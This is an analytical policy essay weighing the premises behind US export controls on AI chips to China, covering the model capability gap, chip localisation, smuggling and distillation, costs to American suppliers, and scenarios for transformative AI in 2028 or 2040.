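China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put the gap at around 3% by October, the lowest on record. In late November, Ahmed's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (2026) warned of a lag of up to nine months. A percentage cannot be converted directly into months, because the last few points on a test can take a long time to gain.

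The difference in capability that a month's lag represents also changes over time. DeepSeek-V3.2 came out in December 2025, nine points behind Google's Gemini 3 Pro on Epoch AI's index. OpenAI's o3 had scored higher than V3.2 seven and a half months earlier. For early 2026, Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models, which anyone can download, were eight points but only four months behind the best closed ones. The best open-weight models are mostly Chinese, so this is a fair if imperfect comparison. The lag in months had almost halved while the difference in capability had barely changed, because American models were improving faster. In cybersecurity, Mantell and Stewart (2026) put the open-weight lag at six to seven months in October in *The Epoch Brief*.

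### Does a small gap mean compute matters little?

The most natural objection to the first premise is that, if compute decided everything, Chinese models should be years behind by now, because Chinese companies can make so few chips. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper in favour of tighter controls, argues that Chinese laboratories have kept up by exploiting loopholes and copying American models.

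The same paper attributes most past gains in AI to more compute. Seven months later, Anthropic's own chief science officer, Kaplan, attributed most recent gains to algorithms, though he agrees with the paper that finding better algorithms takes compute. If he is right, the first premise still holds, but a country needs a large total stock of chips rather than one enormous cluster.

The steady gap is hard to interpret because nobody knows what would have happened without the controls. McGuire judges that China equals or surpasses the United States in data, talent, algorithms and electricity. If he is right, Chinese laboratories might have caught up by now with unlimited chips, and the steady gap is a success for the controls. But a follower may also trail by about half a year because copying takes that long, in which case the gap would be the same without the controls.

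The timing makes the early data even less informative. Chinese companies could buy Nvidia's H800 until late 2023 and foreign high-bandwidth memory until the end of 2024, so many of the models released up to 2025 ran on hardware that the first rules barely restricted. The controls should have had more effect on models released from 2026 onwards.

Comparing Chinese laboratories with each other would help show how much compute matters. If those with many rented Nvidia chips consistently beat equally skilled ones with few, it matters a great deal. That premise would be in serious doubt if a Chinese laboratory matched the best American models on unpublished tests, disclosed all the compute it had used, including for experiments, and could show that it had not copied those models.

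### Localisation before and after 2022

The objection to the second premise is that controls speed up the replacement of American products. The shares of Chinese purchases that go to Chinese suppliers have risen since 2022. Blablová and Rahman give the figures for Nvidia's market share, and the later figure comes from Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang. They also identify iFlytek's Spark 3.5 as the first language model reportedly trained entirely on Chinese hardware.

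| | Before the controls, or in 2022 | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Chipmaking equipment from Chinese suppliers | About 10% | 35% in 2025 |
| Nvidia's share of China's AI chip market | About 90% | About 50% in May 2025 |
| Language models trained entirely on Chinese hardware | None reported | The first in January 2024 |

China sought self-sufficiency in chips long before the October 2022 controls. It set up its national chip fund in 2014, and its 2017 AI plan listed hardware among the country's weaknesses. Anthropic cites such policies to argue that the controls did not cause China's drive for self-sufficiency.

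That is true of the government's ambitions, but less true of what companies bought, because they had little reason to choose Chinese machines while they could get better ones. The estimated effect of the controls depends on how fast the Chinese share of equipment purchases would have risen without them. At two percentage points a year, the share would have reached 16% in 2025, and the controls would account for 19 of the 25 points gained. At six points a year, they would account for only seven.

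Researchers could better judge whether the controls caused the change by comparing types of machine. If they did, the Chinese share should have risen fastest for restricted machines, starting soon after each restriction. Stockpiling and the government's quotas for domestic equipment would complicate the comparison, but it would still be better evidence than a national average.

The reply to the objection is that overall localisation matters less than the hardest steps, above all lithography and high-bandwidth memory. A factory that buys 90% of its machines at home still cannot work without lithography. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reports Epoch AI's finding that disruptions in the chip supply chain would hit China harder than the United States. McGuire expects Huawei's output of computing power to fall to 2% of Nvidia's in 2027, even on generous assumptions about Huawei's production.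 The clearest sign that the second premise was failing would be if China produced high-bandwidth memory and immersion lithography scanners on a large scale without foreign parts.

### Smuggled chips and copied models

Enforcement is the weakest part of the case for export controls so far. Smuggled and rented Nvidia chips may give Chinese companies more compute than Huawei's entire output. Supporters reply that controls still make chips more expensive and harder to obtain reliably, even when some companies evade them, and that Washington only began to restrict large rentals in November 2026. A better test of the third premise would be to compare Nvidia's shipments each year with the chips that inspectors can find.

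Export controls on hardware also do nothing to stop distillation. In a joint report on Chinese models, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) concludes that much of China's apparent progress rests on capabilities taken from American models, and that American firms help supply the training data. The report is political as well as investigative, and the companies that complain of copying compete with those they accuse.

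tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026), in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, make a useful distinction between homegrown and US-derived capabilities. Homegrown capabilities come from China's own compute, talent and data. The rest come from smuggled chips, distillation, training environments bought from American firms, espionage, returning employees and the use of American models in research. They pick out distillation as potentially both important and fixable.

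If distillation matters as much as suspected, Chinese models should fall further behind as American companies block it. But the restrictions on renting chips began at about the same time, so if the gap is wider in 2027, it will be hard to tell which measure caused it.

### What the controls cost American suppliers

The best evidence on lost sales comes from the Federal Reserve Bank of New York. *Securing Technological Leadership?* (Crosignani, Han and colleagues, 2024) examines what happened to American companies when BIS put one of their Chinese customers on a control list. It covers 732 Chinese companies and institutions on these lists, 92 of which could be matched to American suppliers.

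For share prices, they used 250 listings between 2010 and 2022 that affected 156 suppliers. They estimated the return each share would normally have earned, given movements in the wider market, and added up the differences from 10 days before the announcement to 20 days after:

abnormal return = Σ (actual return − expected return)

The affected suppliers lost 2.5% of their market value, an average of $857 million each and $130 billion in total. This implies that the average supplier was worth about $34 billion.

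To measure effects on the business itself, the economists compared suppliers with American companies of similar size in the same industry that also exported to China but not to listed customers. They followed both groups from three years before the listing to three years after.

- Suppliers ended 50–75% more relationships with Chinese customers that were not themselves on a list, and formed 60–68% fewer new ones in China.
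- They did not gain customers in the United States or in friendly countries to make up for this.
- Revenue, profitability and employment fell, but capital spending did not fall significantly.

The listed Chinese companies found new Chinese suppliers, and their existing suppliers outside the United States increased their revenue. ASML benefited until the Dutch government restricted its exports. This supports the view that one country's controls can help its competitors, and is a strong reason to get allies to join.

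The $130 billion is the total loss in share value across many listings, not an annual cost. Most of the listings also came before the October 2022 chip controls. The finding that suppliers could not replace their customers probably doesn't apply well to today's AI chips, because demand elsewhere exceeds what Nvidia can produce. It may apply better to the makers of older chipmaking machines. In a follow-up study, Crosignani, Han and Macchiavelli find that American mutual funds performed worse if they held more shares in affected suppliers.

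Share prices do not measure the benefits to national security, so the study alone cannot settle the fourth premise. It also does not include the diplomatic consequences. China's mineral controls did enough harm in 2025 that Washington suspended the Affiliates Rule, and the dispute over ASML has irritated the Dutch.

The benefits are disputed too. Williams (2026) argues in *China's Open-Weight Challenge to U.S. AI Leadership* that the United States has bet on the most advanced models and could be losing ground to cheaper, open ones. The House Homeland Security Committee found that Chinese open-weight models were widely used across the American economy and that no American equivalent matched their price and performance. CAISI found V4 Pro cheaper than GPT-5.4 mini, an American model of similar ability, on five of seven benchmarks. A country could therefore preserve a lead of several months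 and still lose much of the market.

Cybersecurity is the best example of how much a lead of a few months can matter. Anthropic gave selected partners access to Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, and Firefox's developers then fixed more security bugs in one month than in all of 2025. In July, UK AISI and CAISI found that Kimi K3 could complete the simulated attack on a weakly defended network in one of ten attempts. Even a three-month lead is valuable if defenders use it well, and it may achieve more than a longer lead in which they leave the bugs unfixed.

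### Positions on the policy

Supporters of tighter controls think the United States has not yet tried them properly. Anthropic believes that closing the loopholes and stopping distillation could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months by 2028. The upper end of that range would exceed the largest gap Epoch AI has measured since 2023, which was 14 months. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in holding back Chinese competitors. McGuire warns against loosening the controls. He calculates that selling China three million H200s in 2026 would give it more computing power than it could make for itself in a year until at least 2028 or 2029.

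Nvidia argues that America keeps its lead by having the world, including China, build on American technology. China provided 20–25% of Nvidia's revenue before the controls, according to McGuire, and that money could pay for research. Chinese developers would also help improve CUDA instead of Huawei's CANN. Huang said in 2025 that China was "right behind us", and told Donald Trump that continued exports were necessary for American leadership.

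Nvidia's argument has considerable merit when applied to software, and its shrinking market share shows how much business it could lose. But Huawei can already sell every good chip it makes. While that lasts, an extra Nvidia chip mostly adds to China's total compute and takes few orders from Huawei. Beijing also discouraged purchases of the H20 when Washington allowed them. McGuire sees that as a bargaining tactic to get better chips, but it could equally have been an attempt to protect Huawei. Nvidia's argument would be much stronger if Chinese factories had spare capacity and Huawei's sales fell whenever Nvidia's rose.

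The Chinese government regards the controls as an attempt to hold back its development in the name of security. On that view, self-sufficiency is a sensible precaution against a supplier that openly wants to stay ahead, whatever the exact rules. Beijing also uses licences to control exports of minerals and technology, so it does not object to export controls as such. Anthropic suspects that Chinese officials and state media call the controls futile to influence Washington, and points out that Chinese AI executives complain of their effects. Both groups could be sincere, because a shortage can hurt laboratories now and still lead to a domestic industry later.

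Some critics of export controls would rather restrict how chips are used than who owns them. A government could let Chinese companies rent compute for ordinary business, require providers to check for military work, and cut off customers who break the rules. This would preserve sales and leverage, but a customer who trains a model in secret would keep the weights after being cut off, and nobody can recall an open-weight model after its release.

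Others hope for negotiated limits on AI development. Limits would need verification, which is easier if advanced chips come from few factories and governments know where the chips are. Export controls help with verification, but they may also make an agreement less attractive to China, because a limit that froze the present gap would leave China permanently behind. Anthropic supports talks on safety and thinks they will go better if the United States has a large lead.

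A lead could also make it safer for American companies to slow down without an agreement. Amodei (2026), Anthropic's chief executive and a prominent supporter of chip controls, calls in *We Must Pace the Frontier* for a slower pace so that work on preventing risks can keep up. For tilmanr and Schaeffer, the important question is therefore how the gap would change during a slowdown. Suppose American models are six months ahead and American companies halve their pace. If Chinese laboratories could keep their old speed without help from American models, they would catch up in a year. If half of their progress came from American models and slowed with them, they would need two years.

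### If transformative AI comes in 2028, or in 2040

Transformative AI usually means systems that change the economy or the balance of power as deeply as the Industrial Revolution did. Anthropic expects it by 2028. The second premise looks strong on that timetable, because no serious forecast has China getting EUV machines in volume by then, and its memory makers are only starting to produce advanced HBM. Faster substitution would do the United States little harm if the new factories opened too late to matter.

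Enforcement would be critical, however. A chip that China buys, smuggles or rents in 2027 would be available at the decisive time, whereas a new ban on lithography machines would have had only about a year to reduce production. The US government would gain more from policing chip sales, remote access and distillation than from more equipment rules. Chinese retaliation would also be at its most dangerous, because the United States could not replace Chinese yttrium much before 2028.

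If transformative AI arrives in 2040, today's lead in models would matter very little, because Chinese laboratories have matched each generation of models within about a year. The lead in manufacturing could last longer, but the second premise becomes much less certain. The AI Futures Project expects China to reach large-scale production with domestic EUV machines between 2037 and 2044. If export controls brought that production forward from 2041 to 2038, they would end the chokepoint just before it was most useful.

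Over such a period, growth rates matter more than the present gap. Huawei's output is now about 4% of Nvidia's. If that ratio grew by 20% a year, Huawei would take about 18 years to catch up, but if it doubled every year, Huawei would take less than five. Lost revenue and strain on alliances would also build up for much longer, so a policy for 2040 would need allied governments still willing to enforce it after several elections.

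The effect of export controls is hardest to judge in the early 2030s. By then China may have useful immersion scanners and much more memory, but probably no commercial EUV machines. Controls on chip sales would become less effective as Huawei's output grew, but controls on EUV machines, their parts and the engineers who maintain them could still limit the quality of its chips.
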